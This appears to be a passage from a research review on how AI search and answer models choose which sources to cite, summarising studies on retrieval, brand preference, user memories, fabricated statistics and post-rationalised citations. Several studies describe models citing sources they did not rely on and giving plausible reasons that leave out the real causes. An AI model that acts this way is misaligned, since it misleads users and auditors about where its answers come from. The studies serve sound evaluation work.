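Citations are hard to interpret mainly because they depend on both what the search retrieved and what the model selected. All of Suzgun and colleagues' questions came from BBC articles, yet Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its website and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its articles without permission, so it is more likely that its articles never reached Claude than that Claude considers the BBC unreliable.

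When Chen and Koudas re-ran searches, how often and how high a page appeared explained 32% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, whereas all the page features together explained 2.8%. Retrieval was bound to do well in this comparison, because ChatGPT can't cite a page that its search hasn't returned. The two figures also don't measure separate influences, since matching the question helps a page get retrieved. Still, a study of page features alone leaves out most of what determines a citation.

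Looking only at retrieved pages helps but doesn't completely solve the problem. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its search results and 3.5% of those in positions 11 to 20. The search system may have put the best pages first, or the model may favour whatever it reads first. Chen and Koudas shuffled the sources and found that the second explanation is partly right for GPT-5.4 nano, which they couldn't have learned from the logs alone.

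A second problem is that page features tend to occur together. When Moore and Dunne compared pages across websites, faster pages appeared to get fewer citations, because large brands tend to have slow pages and many citations. The effect largely vanished when they compared pages within the same website. Even within a website, though, pages can differ in several ways at once. A page that closely matches customers' questions may also be better written or have more links from elsewhere. Links can also result from citations. Chen and Koudas found that pages with more websites linking to them had more citations, but they counted the links after collecting the citations, so some of the links may have come from people who found the page through an answer engine.

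A feature can also look helpful or harmful depending on which pages the researchers compare. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish websites that appear only in AI answers from those that appear only in ordinary search results. The number of outgoing links was its second most useful feature, and websites with more links were more likely to be classified as appearing in AI answers. In Moore and Dunne's data, pages with more outgoing links had fewer citations than other pages on the same website, and Chen and Koudas found no clear difference. All three results could be right, but a publisher who read only the first might add links for no benefit.

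The third problem is circular predictors, which researchers build from the outcome they are trying to predict. Zhen and colleagues wanted to explain whether an answer's use of each source was nominal, general or deep. They had assigned these labels by giving each citation a similarity score from 0 to 1 and dividing the scale at 0.30 and 0.65. Using the score to predict the label is like using people's ages to predict whether they are adults. When the statistical model included the score and another variable that nearly duplicated the label, its R-squared, the share of variation it explains, reached 0.97. Those two variables accounted for 95.8% of the explanation. The researchers therefore excluded such variables and warn against treating a high R-squared as a sign of success.

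Moore and Dunne's finding about "domain authority" has a similar flaw. They report that it matters about six times as much as any page feature other than the match with the questions. But they measure a website's authority by the average citation count of its pages (on a logarithmic scale), then use that average to predict the same pages' citation counts. Even if they left each page's own count out of the average, the result would show only that engines often cite pages from websites they often cite, not that they respond to reputation. This measure explained 32% of the variation in the data used to fit it. When Chen and Koudas tested how well a page's website predicted citations for pages they had held back, the website explained 4% of the variation.

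Moore and Dunne acknowledge that their measures of how well titles and paragraphs match the questions are also partly circular, because they compare each page only with the questions that led engines to cite it. Their main result avoids this by using all of a client's questions, including those for which the engines didn't cite the page.

Citation patterns change quickly. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation between a website's pages any two periods shared. For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. A model's explanation may therefore disagree with older citation data only because the engine has changed since the data were collected.

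### What users' votes reward

Users' votes on answers with citations may indicate what training on human preferences encourages. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 from people comparing answers by two unnamed models. Jiang and colleagues later took their 80 questions from this collection.

Miroyan and colleagues modeled how differences between two answers relate to each answer's chance of winning. Answers with more citations won more often (a coefficient of 0.209), as did longer answers (0.334). For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims they were cited for. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and almost the same, 0.27, for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

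The type of source mattered less than the number of citations. Controlling for that number, answers that cited technology websites, community blogs or social media did slightly better (coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073), and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too broad for the question or too out of date for news.

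These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. They also don't show what any company trained its models on. But training on votes like these would probably encourage a model to cite more pages, with almost as much reward for an irrelevant page as for one that supports the claim. The model could still give accuracy as its reason for choosing sources, because the votes are on its answers, not its explanations. Training on other raters' choices might have a different effect, since the researchers whose choices Hou and colleagues analysed were less likely to prefer an answer with more citations.

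## What changes a model's choice of source when all else is held fixed?

Researchers can separate a model's own preferences from the effects of the search by fixing the candidate sources and changing one thing at a time. But these experiments measure different behaviours: which sources a model cites in a written answer, which item it selects from a list, or how far a source shifts its numerical estimate.

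### Citations among 120 papers

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured which papers models cite when given little information beyond each paper's topic. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. The researchers kept each paper's title and abstract but replaced its authors with one invented surname, gave it a random publication year from 2017 to 2022, and hid its venue and citation count.

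Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. For each prompt, a model saw 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and wrote a short review or a position piece citing at most ten of them. In a pilot without the ten-paper limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

As a baseline, Alemohammad and colleagues kept each prompt's 30 papers and number of citations but picked the cited papers at random. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 15.6% of these random citations, rather than 10%, because some papers appeared on more lists and some were picked more often by chance. In the models' answers, the most-cited tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the citations.

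The papers that models never cited are even stronger evidence of a preference. Each paper appeared on about 30 lists, and the models cited about a third of the papers they were shown. If a model had no lasting preference among the papers, it would have about a three in 100,000 chance of never citing a given paper. But each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited.

The models also tended to favour the same papers. For each model, the researchers calculated how far each paper's citation rate was above or below the rate for random picks, and these figures had an average correlation of 0.65 between models. The correlation was only somewhat higher between models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83) than between models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). If a GPT model and a Claude model cite the same paper, those citations are therefore not two independent recommendations.

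The models tended to favour papers about the core methods of distillation over papers that applied it to problems such as detecting objects in 3D. An index that counted words like "teacher" and "student" and subtracted the count of words like "video" and "speech" correlated at 0.54 with the models' shared preferences. The index is rough, and the researchers chose its words themselves.

### Testing whether the text was responsible

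All 120 papers are public, so the models may have learned during training which ones researchers cite most, and recognised them from their abstracts. To test whether the preferences depended on exact wording, Alemohammad and colleagues had each of the eleven models rewrite every title and abstract, then gave the rewritten versions to GPT-5 mini. Four models' rewrites kept the meaning while sharing at most 5% of their five-word sequences with the originals. GPT-5 mini's preferences among these correlated at 0.96 to 1.00 with its original preferences, after a correction for noise. The lowest correlations, about 0.92, came from two models' rewrites that summarised the abstracts and lost some content.

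This rules out a memory that depends on the wording. A model could still recognise a paper from its ideas, as the researchers acknowledge.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the original titles and abstracts so that each record received another paper's text but kept its surname, year and places on the lists. They then checked whether GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the text or stayed with the record. Across six shuffles, the text accounted for 96% of the combined effect of text and record, and the record's effect was indistinguishable from zero. Across three shuffles with GPT-4.1 mini, the text accounted for 98%.

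Alemohammad and colleagues then varied the other factors separately to see how much each contributed to the differences between papers' citation rates. For GPT-5 mini, the content accounted for 89.4% of the variation, the surname and year together for 5.3%, the order of the list for 1.5%, and the choice of competing papers for 0.3%. The type of task and the variation between reruns accounted for the rest.

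Most of the effect of the surname and year came from the surname, and the year alone explained less than 2%. The surname's effect is odd because the researchers had assigned the names at random. GPT-5 mini cited papers more often under some surnames than others, and neither the length of the name nor its first letter explained the difference.

These percentages are each paper's average over many prompts, and they don't show how much order affects a particular answer. Because the order was random in every prompt, any advantage from coming first was spread over all the papers and mostly cancelled out. Individual answers are also less stable than the averages. When GPT-5 mini answered the same prompt again, typically only about seven of its ten citations were the same.

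The competing papers matter more to a single citation than the 0.3% figure suggests. In a later stage, the researchers added papers written by the models to the pool, so the number of real papers on each list varied by chance. For every additional real paper, GPT-5 became 2.6 percentage points less likely to cite a given real paper. The effect was 3.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and indistinguishable from zero for two of the eight models tested. If GPT-5 justified one of these citations only by the paper's merits, it would omit that the paper had faced weak competition.

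### How experts chose

Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether some papers are simply better to cite, so that any informed reader would prefer them. They had eight researchers who knew the field choose from the same lists, with the same limit, for 53 of the prompts. The experts' most-cited tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% for random picks and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models on the same prompts. The experts only had to pick papers, whereas the models had to write a text, but when the models were asked for just a list of citations, their top tenth still received 22.9% to 34.5%.

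This comparison is weaker than it looks because one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, which makes it close to a comparison between eleven models and one person. That person's choices were indistinguishable from random picks, which could reflect broad tastes or a lack of care. The other seven experts may have had opposite preferences that cancelled out when their choices were combined.

The researchers estimate that any preference in the experts' pooled choices was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's, though they don't present this as a formal confidence limit. The result is good evidence that these experts didn't share the models' preferences, but it provides little evidence about experts in general.

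### Reasons that the experiment could check

The random surnames and years would make some explanations easy to check. If GPT-5 mini said that it generally cited papers in this experiment because they were recent, that would be a poor explanation, since the displayed year had very little effect on its citations. Pointing to the author's expertise would be worse, since the author doesn't exist. If the model said that it chose papers central to the field, that would fit its preference for core methods.

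A claim about a paper's reputation would be harder to judge. If the model had learned of the paper's standing during training and recognised the paper from its abstract, "this is an influential paper" could be a faithful explanation, even though nothing on the list supports it. The experiment can't distinguish this from the model judging for itself that the paper looks citable, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave the question open.

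They also didn't ask the models to explain their citations. The prompts in their appendices request only a review, a position piece or a list of citations. The study therefore provides evidence about what drives these models' citations, but no explanations to compare it with.

Its findings about credentials are also narrow. A surname alone reveals little about an author's credentials, so the small effect of surnames doesn't show that models would ignore an author's record if they could see it. Jinadu and colleagues' experiment tests that better because it displayed such details and swapped them between papers. Accuracy did not vary in a controlled way.

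### How a page presents its facts

*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) also measured citing, but with real web pages. GPT-5.4 searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions, and the researchers saved each session so they could replay it with one change and have the model write only the final answer again. For 113 questions, they used two pages from the same search that appeared to support the same fact. A human reviewer later confirmed that both pages supported the fact in 103 of these pairs.

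The researchers had another model rewrite one page of each pair in two ways, as continuous prose and as structured text with headings, short paragraphs and lists or tables. Both versions were meant to contain the same facts. GPT-5.4 cited the prose version about 2.7 times per answer, and the structured version an average of 0.50 times more (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The other page in the pair lost almost no citations.

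The effect on whether the answer cited the page at all was less clear. The estimated increase was 4.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −1.4 to 10.4. Selvam and Ghosh calculate that the study could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more. Structure therefore seems to bring more citations to a page the model is already likely to cite, but it may or may not help a page get cited in the first place.

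This result doesn't give publishers good reason to add bullet points, because the two versions differed in wording as well as layout. When the researchers kept the exact words of the prose version and put each sentence on its own line of a list, the share of answers citing the page rose by 6.7 points across all the pairs, but fell by an average of 5.0 points in a subset of 30 cases that they ran twice.

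Still, the experiment shows how a reasonable justification can miss the cause of a difference. If GPT-5.4's explanation for citing the structured page more often were that the page was accurate and relevant, those qualities would not account for the difference, because the prose version was supposed to have them too.

Selvam and Ghosh also tested the effect of position. In the original sessions, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search's results and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth, a gap of 42.3 points. When they swapped the two pages of a pair, the higher position added 7.9 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it added nothing in a further 56 pairs.

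So most of the original gap probably arose because the search engine put better pages first. Chen and Koudas found that order had a larger effect, but they tested a smaller model with eight sources in a list. Many of Selvam and Ghosh's swaps moved a page by only a place or two.

Repeating a session without any change reversed 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page. When someone asks GPT-5.4 to justify a citation, they may therefore be asking about a choice that would have been different on another run, for no reason the model could name.

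### The name of the source

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured which search results models select, rather than which sources they cite. Twelve models acted as agents, searching the web for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. They saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, a text snippet and a web address. They could select as many as they liked but couldn't open the pages.

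Song and colleagues compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, as judged by a language model that couldn't see which website each result came from. They rotated every list so that each result appeared once in each position. They estimated how strongly each agent favoured each website using a statistical model that converts paired comparisons into ratings.

Across the four most common websites in each of the three areas, models favoured or disfavoured the website to a statistically significant degree in 110 of the 144 model-website pairs. The median favoured website had a 15-point advantage over an average one, and the median disfavoured website an 18-point disadvantage. All twelve models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six disfavoured Expedia.

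Two hotels can meet the same requirements and differ in other ways, so these figures don't show that the website's name was responsible. To test that, Song and colleagues took pairs of results, one from a favoured website and one from a disfavoured one, and swapped the displayed sources while keeping the titles and text. They then measured the difference between the shares of choices that went to results under each name.

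| Area | Smallest gap among the 12 models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 19.2 points | 64.7 points |
| Accommodation | 2.5 points | 24.1 points |
| Scholarly papers | 8.8 points | 21.4 points |

The gap favoured the same side for every model in every area, though three of the results for accommodation were not statistically significant. The name of a source therefore affects which sources all twelve models select. The figures for scholarly papers are the most relevant to citation, but choosing a search result is a different task from supporting a sentence. Schuster and colleagues' experiments with source labels differ from both tasks because the texts of their sources gave conflicting facts.

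Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, the median agent selected the worse one 68% of the time. With the websites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. But the researchers had classified the websites using selections from the same runs. A website whose results were unattractive for reasons other than its name would be classified as disfavoured and would also tend to lose these comparisons, so the name may not explain the whole difference.

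Song and colleagues also ran a small test of the reasons the agents gave. When a shopper specified a price but the listing didn't show one, they noticed agents justifying a choice by saying the favoured retailer usually had low prices. If that was the real reason, showing the same suitable price for both products should weaken the preference.

Showing prices reduced the preference for the favoured retailer in all five models tested, but by very different amounts. Tulu 3 8B selected that retailer's product 87.6% of the time without prices and 59.3% with them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. Assumptions about price seem to have been an important reason for Tulu's preference, but at most a small part of the reason for Qwen's. Some of the remaining preference may be due to differences between the products, since the researchers did not swap the retailer names in this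 test.

An instruction that the web address had no relation to the price changed the selections by at most 1.3 points. Contradicting the assumption, with an instruction that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap, had a larger effect and reduced selections of the favoured retailer's product by 7.4 to 22.5 points.

Such preferences can come from training meant only to reward good choices. Song and colleagues invented pairs of retailers and trained three small models on examples of better and worse products. In one version, one retailer's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples. When the models later chose between two products that met the request equally well, they picked that retailer 70% to 75% of the time. When the name had appeared on the better product in only half of the training examples, they picked it about 50% of the time.

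A model trained like this could give the explanation that it looks for the product that best meets the request. That explanation would accurately describe what the training rewarded, but it would leave out the retailer's name, which the model had learned to use as a shortcut.

### What the system remembers about the user

Some factors that affect which sources a model cites have nothing to do with the sources. Many AI products store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested whether one stored sentence changes which sources a model cites. The experiment used three GPT-6 models from OpenAI and three recent Claude models from Anthropic.

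The models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, in an order that Hagar shuffled between repetitions. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar compared each answer produced with a stored memory to one produced from the same list without the memory.

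A memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher had the largest effect. It raised the chance that the publisher was among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. GPT-6 Luna cited the named right-leaning publisher in its first three citations in 58% of answers, up from 8%. The Claude models already cited six or seven of the ten articles, so the memory mostly moved the favoured publisher nearer the front. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

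The models also responded to less direct cues. When the memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three citations shifted right by about as much as if one answer in five had swapped a left-leaning source for a right-leaning one. The shift for Democrats was smaller and not statistically significant, but the citations already leaned left without any memory. Telling the models that the user was a college professor or an estate agent had no significant effect.

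Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It increased citations of the articles with false claims by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 cited these articles in 24% of its answers without the memory and 54% with it. The rate rose from 6% to 20% for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 26% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but neither change was statistically significant. The OpenAI models never cited the articles. Hagar didn't count how many answers endorsed the articles, so some may have cited them critically.

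In these experiments, a more faithful explanation of why an answer cited a particular newspaper would often be that the user likes it, though a user who asks will probably expect a reason about the newspaper itself. The model could in principle give the more faithful explanation, because the memory of the user's preference is in its input. An auditor who reads only the question, the articles and the answer could not tell that this explanation was missing.

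### Accuracy and the appearance of accuracy

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models discount statistics that can't be right. They measured how much a source influenced a model's estimate, not whether the model cited it. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures for customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. One source was an analyst, and the researchers varied the support given for the analyst's figure.

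In the retention chat, for example, the analyst sometimes reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would normally give an interval more than 50 times as wide. In other versions, the analyst described the same method with a realistic interval or with no statistics. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources).

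An influence of 0 means that the model followed the other sources, and 1 means that it followed the analyst. In one case, the other sources put retention at about 82%, while the analyst claimed 49% with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but then proposed 52% to 55%, which gives the analyst an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself and were told to look for statistical problems. But in the group chats where no one else supported the analyst, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones, averaged over the three scenarios. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources.

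That conclusion is weaker for the advertising scenario, where the models identified the flaw in at most 23% of reviews and so could hardly have been expected to discount it. The other two scenarios are fairer tests. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, where 25% would mean that the model weighted them equally.

| Model | Retention: no statistics | Retention: valid | Retention: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
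|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same weight whether the analyst reported impossible statistics or none. They seem to have ignored the fabricated numbers, but they didn't reduce the analyst's weight for reporting them. The other three models gave the numbers partial credit.

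In the disease scenario, the fabricated figure was an implausibly high correlation, and all six models gave the analyst more weight with this figure than with the valid one. Five of them had identified the problem in at least 75% of reviews. This is the strongest evidence that models can fail to use a check they are able to perform. However, the reviews were an easy test because the models had been told to look for problems and also criticised every valid claim.

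Models also credited fabricated statistics when they judged credibility directly. When asked which source they would rely on most, they chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time if the analyst gave impossible statistics, and 7% to 36% of the time if the analyst gave only a bare figure. Part of this difference is reasonable, because the analyst who gave statistics also described a sound method. When the analyst used technical language that didn't suit the task, the models gave the claim little more weight than a bare figure. They therefore responded more to whether a method sounded appropriate than to whether its results were possible.

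The researchers could read the reasoning of five models. In the retention scenario, this reasoning contained doubts about the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but the models still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of those cases. A reader who saw the doubts might wrongly assume that the model had given the source less weight.

Pradhan and Goley also examined Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 with probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another. When the models read all four sources, probes could tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones (AUC 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo) but did little better than chance at telling valid numbers from impossible ones. When the models read only the analyst's claim, probes could usually tell valid numbers from impossible ones.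 The models may still have represented this difference when they read all four sources, but in a form the probes couldn't detect.

Telling the models to check the numbers made at least one of the six more discerning. Opus's reliance on the analyst fell by 0.24 on the influence scale for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones. Sonnet's fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones, which broadly fits Pradhan and Goley's report that such instructions made models more sceptical of all statistics without helping them distinguish good from bad.

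## Does a citation show that the model relied on the source?

A model can generate an answer from what it learned in training and then add a link to a page that happens to agree, so a citation alone doesn't show that the model relied on the source. A user who asks "Why did you cite this?" usually assumes that the model read the page and used it to write the answer. Most of the experiments described so far measured which sources a model cites, which doesn't show whether those sources shaped the answer.

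### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation faithful if it is correct and the source also had a causal effect on the statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction between "corroborative" sources, which support a statement, and "contributive" sources, which helped produce it.

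Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains that answer. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from memory and then found a document that matched. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation, where a model attaches a citation to a statement it would have made without the source. The answer and the citation look the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell which one happened by opening the document.

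A post-rationalised citation can still help readers check a fact, but it misleads them if they assume it shows where the answer came from.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.

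The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside the two original passages. The researchers counted this as post-rationalisation, because the Nixon passage says nothing about *Rocky* and the model had already given the answer without it.

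They repeated this with three kinds of document. They discarded cases where the new answer didn't contain the original phrase, because they had no matching statement to compare.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase recurred | Model cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
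| Already cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The figure in the paper's abstract, "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", comes from the second row. It is a share of the 476 cases in which the researchers had planted a phrase in a relevant document and the phrase recurred, not of the citations Command R+ normally produces. As a share of all 702 cases, it would be 39%.

The experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation. It doesn't show that the original citations were unfaithful, since the model may have learned the actor's name from the first two passages and then cited every passage that contained it. The difference between 12% and 57% suggests that the model did more than match words, since a passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" looks a little more like evidence than a speech by Nixon does.

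Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents contained enough information to produce the answer. The model repeated the phrase in 57 of the 273 cases in the second row when given only the altered document, and in 111 when given all the documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most altered documents did not contain the claim, which seems right. But 111 of 273 is low, which suggests that the model's answers vary a lot whenever its documents change.

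### Later tests on other models

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model. They told it to give exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the document with the planted phrase generally had to replace the original citation rather than appear alongside it. In one case, the model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added four words of that statement to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

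When Khan and Bhuyan planted phrases in uncited passages, this happened for 14.0% of claims on the question set Wallat and colleagues used, and for 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% on three other sets. These rates are much lower than 57%, but Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and citation format, and did not discard cases in which the phrase failed to recur.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original study lacked. They worked out how often the model would cite the altered passage with nothing planted in it. That rate is zero for uncited passages. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, counting citations anywhere in the new answer can be badly misleading. Between 79% and 90% of these passages were still cited, but all of them would have been cited without the planted text. When they counted only citations for the matching sentence, the rate was 10.6% to 19.7%.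 Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the same statement, so their 55% should not have this flaw.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results could also mean the model was following instructions when it cited the altered passage. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the planted words were in the altered one.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model. The training rewards depended on whether the answers were correct and, for one agent, on its search steps, but never on which passage the agent cited. None of the agents was clearly less likely to follow the planted words, and one was slightly more likely to on one question set. The study could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

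A more direct way to test whether an answer depends on its sources is to edit the sources. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated 1967, so it had used them. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model answered 1037, the correct date, but still cited two of them.

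Across six open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same rate as for answers that followed the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

Some of these answers from memory reflect good judgement, because a model should doubt a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.2% to 4.6%. An earlier version of their test left the true date in passage titles, where the model could still read it, which roughly doubled the rates.

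The models usually followed the passages even when they could give the original value from memory. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims, but it repeated the altered value from the passages for 191 of these. This is good evidence that it relied on the passages for most of its citations in this test. But the test makes the passages contradict the model's memory. On the web the two usually agree, so the answer is the same whichever one the model used.

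Automated checks of whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues had edited the cited passages to contradict those answers, and the checking models missed the contradictions. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to a model answering from memory picking a source that agrees with it. That is plausible in general, but it can't explain this result, because the edited passages disagreed with the answers.

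Researchers can also delete a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives one example in which deleting a cited document had little effect, but deleting any of seven uncited ones changed the output. Deletion is harder to interpret than altering a fact, because a model that relied on the deleted document may get the same information from another.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open-weight models on a related task, legal verdicts. The models named the correct legal authority in at least two thirds of their answers. But on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, replacing that authority with an unrelated one changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time. Some verdicts should have stayed the same, since two laws can lead to the same outcome.

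### Newer models and live search

The evidence on newer models is less direct. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about 225 facts that had changed after their training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, answered from search snippets without opening a page 53.6% of the time. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after he was replaced, and cited an outdated article on PayPal's website. The reply doesn't show whether the model took this from memory or from the search result.

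Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer, which differs from the meaning used here. By their definition, 2.6% of Luna's answers had an unfaithful citation. With a fixed set of search results, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Luna to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers asked open questions and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. One would expect this if the models sometimes answered from memory and then linked to a page they had found.

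Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ten scientific documents for each of 47 questions. The LongEval organisers had marked at least 90% of the documents each model cited as relevant, but another model judged that the cited documents supported only 42% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers and 53% in Claude's. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mostly from memory. However, the test measures whether the documents support the claims rather than whether the models used the documents, and it relies on a single judge model that they had not calibrated.

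### How one small model decides whether to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find what makes it add a citation. They gave the model a simple question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with a single document, and told it to cite the document only when using it. In one run the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in the other it stated an unrelated fact. After the answer, the model could open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

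To find the parts of the model responsible, they used activation patching. As a model processes text, each layer produces internal values, called activations, that later layers use. The researchers copied some of these values from one run into the other and let the model continue. If values from the run with the relevant document make the model cite an irrelevant one, they must carry information that affects the decision. The researchers measured this as

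score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is how strongly the model prefers the bracket to the full stop. A score of 0 means that the copied values made no difference, and 1 means that they fully restored the preference for citing.

Van Dort and Heuss found that a group of components spread across the model's layers, rather than a single one, controlled the decision to cite. They call this group an "attributional ensemble". It was easy to disrupt and hard to activate. Corrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

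The model seems to begin by matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question was worded the same in both runs, but copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other could restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss describe this as a shallow heuristic.

That description may be too harsh. The irrelevant documents were about something else entirely, so checking whether a document mentioned Uganda was a sensible way to tell them from the relevant ones. A better test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model cited that document too, it would be matching names without checking for the answer.

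Van Dort and Heuss also expected that if citing depended on how the model had reached its answer, the values at the answer word, "Kampala", would be among the most important. They were not, and the researchers suggest that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. Amplifying the components by 20% gave the idea some support, because it restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct.

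These results come from one small model, tested mostly on single short documents. They concern whether the model cites at all, not which of several sources it cites. When the researchers amplified the same components on questions with several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, too low to learn much from about how models choose between sources.

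### Explaining the link and explaining the answer

A model may therefore cite a passage because it matches a sentence the model has already written. The criteria models give for choosing sources, such as accuracy, credentials and recency, don't include this reason.

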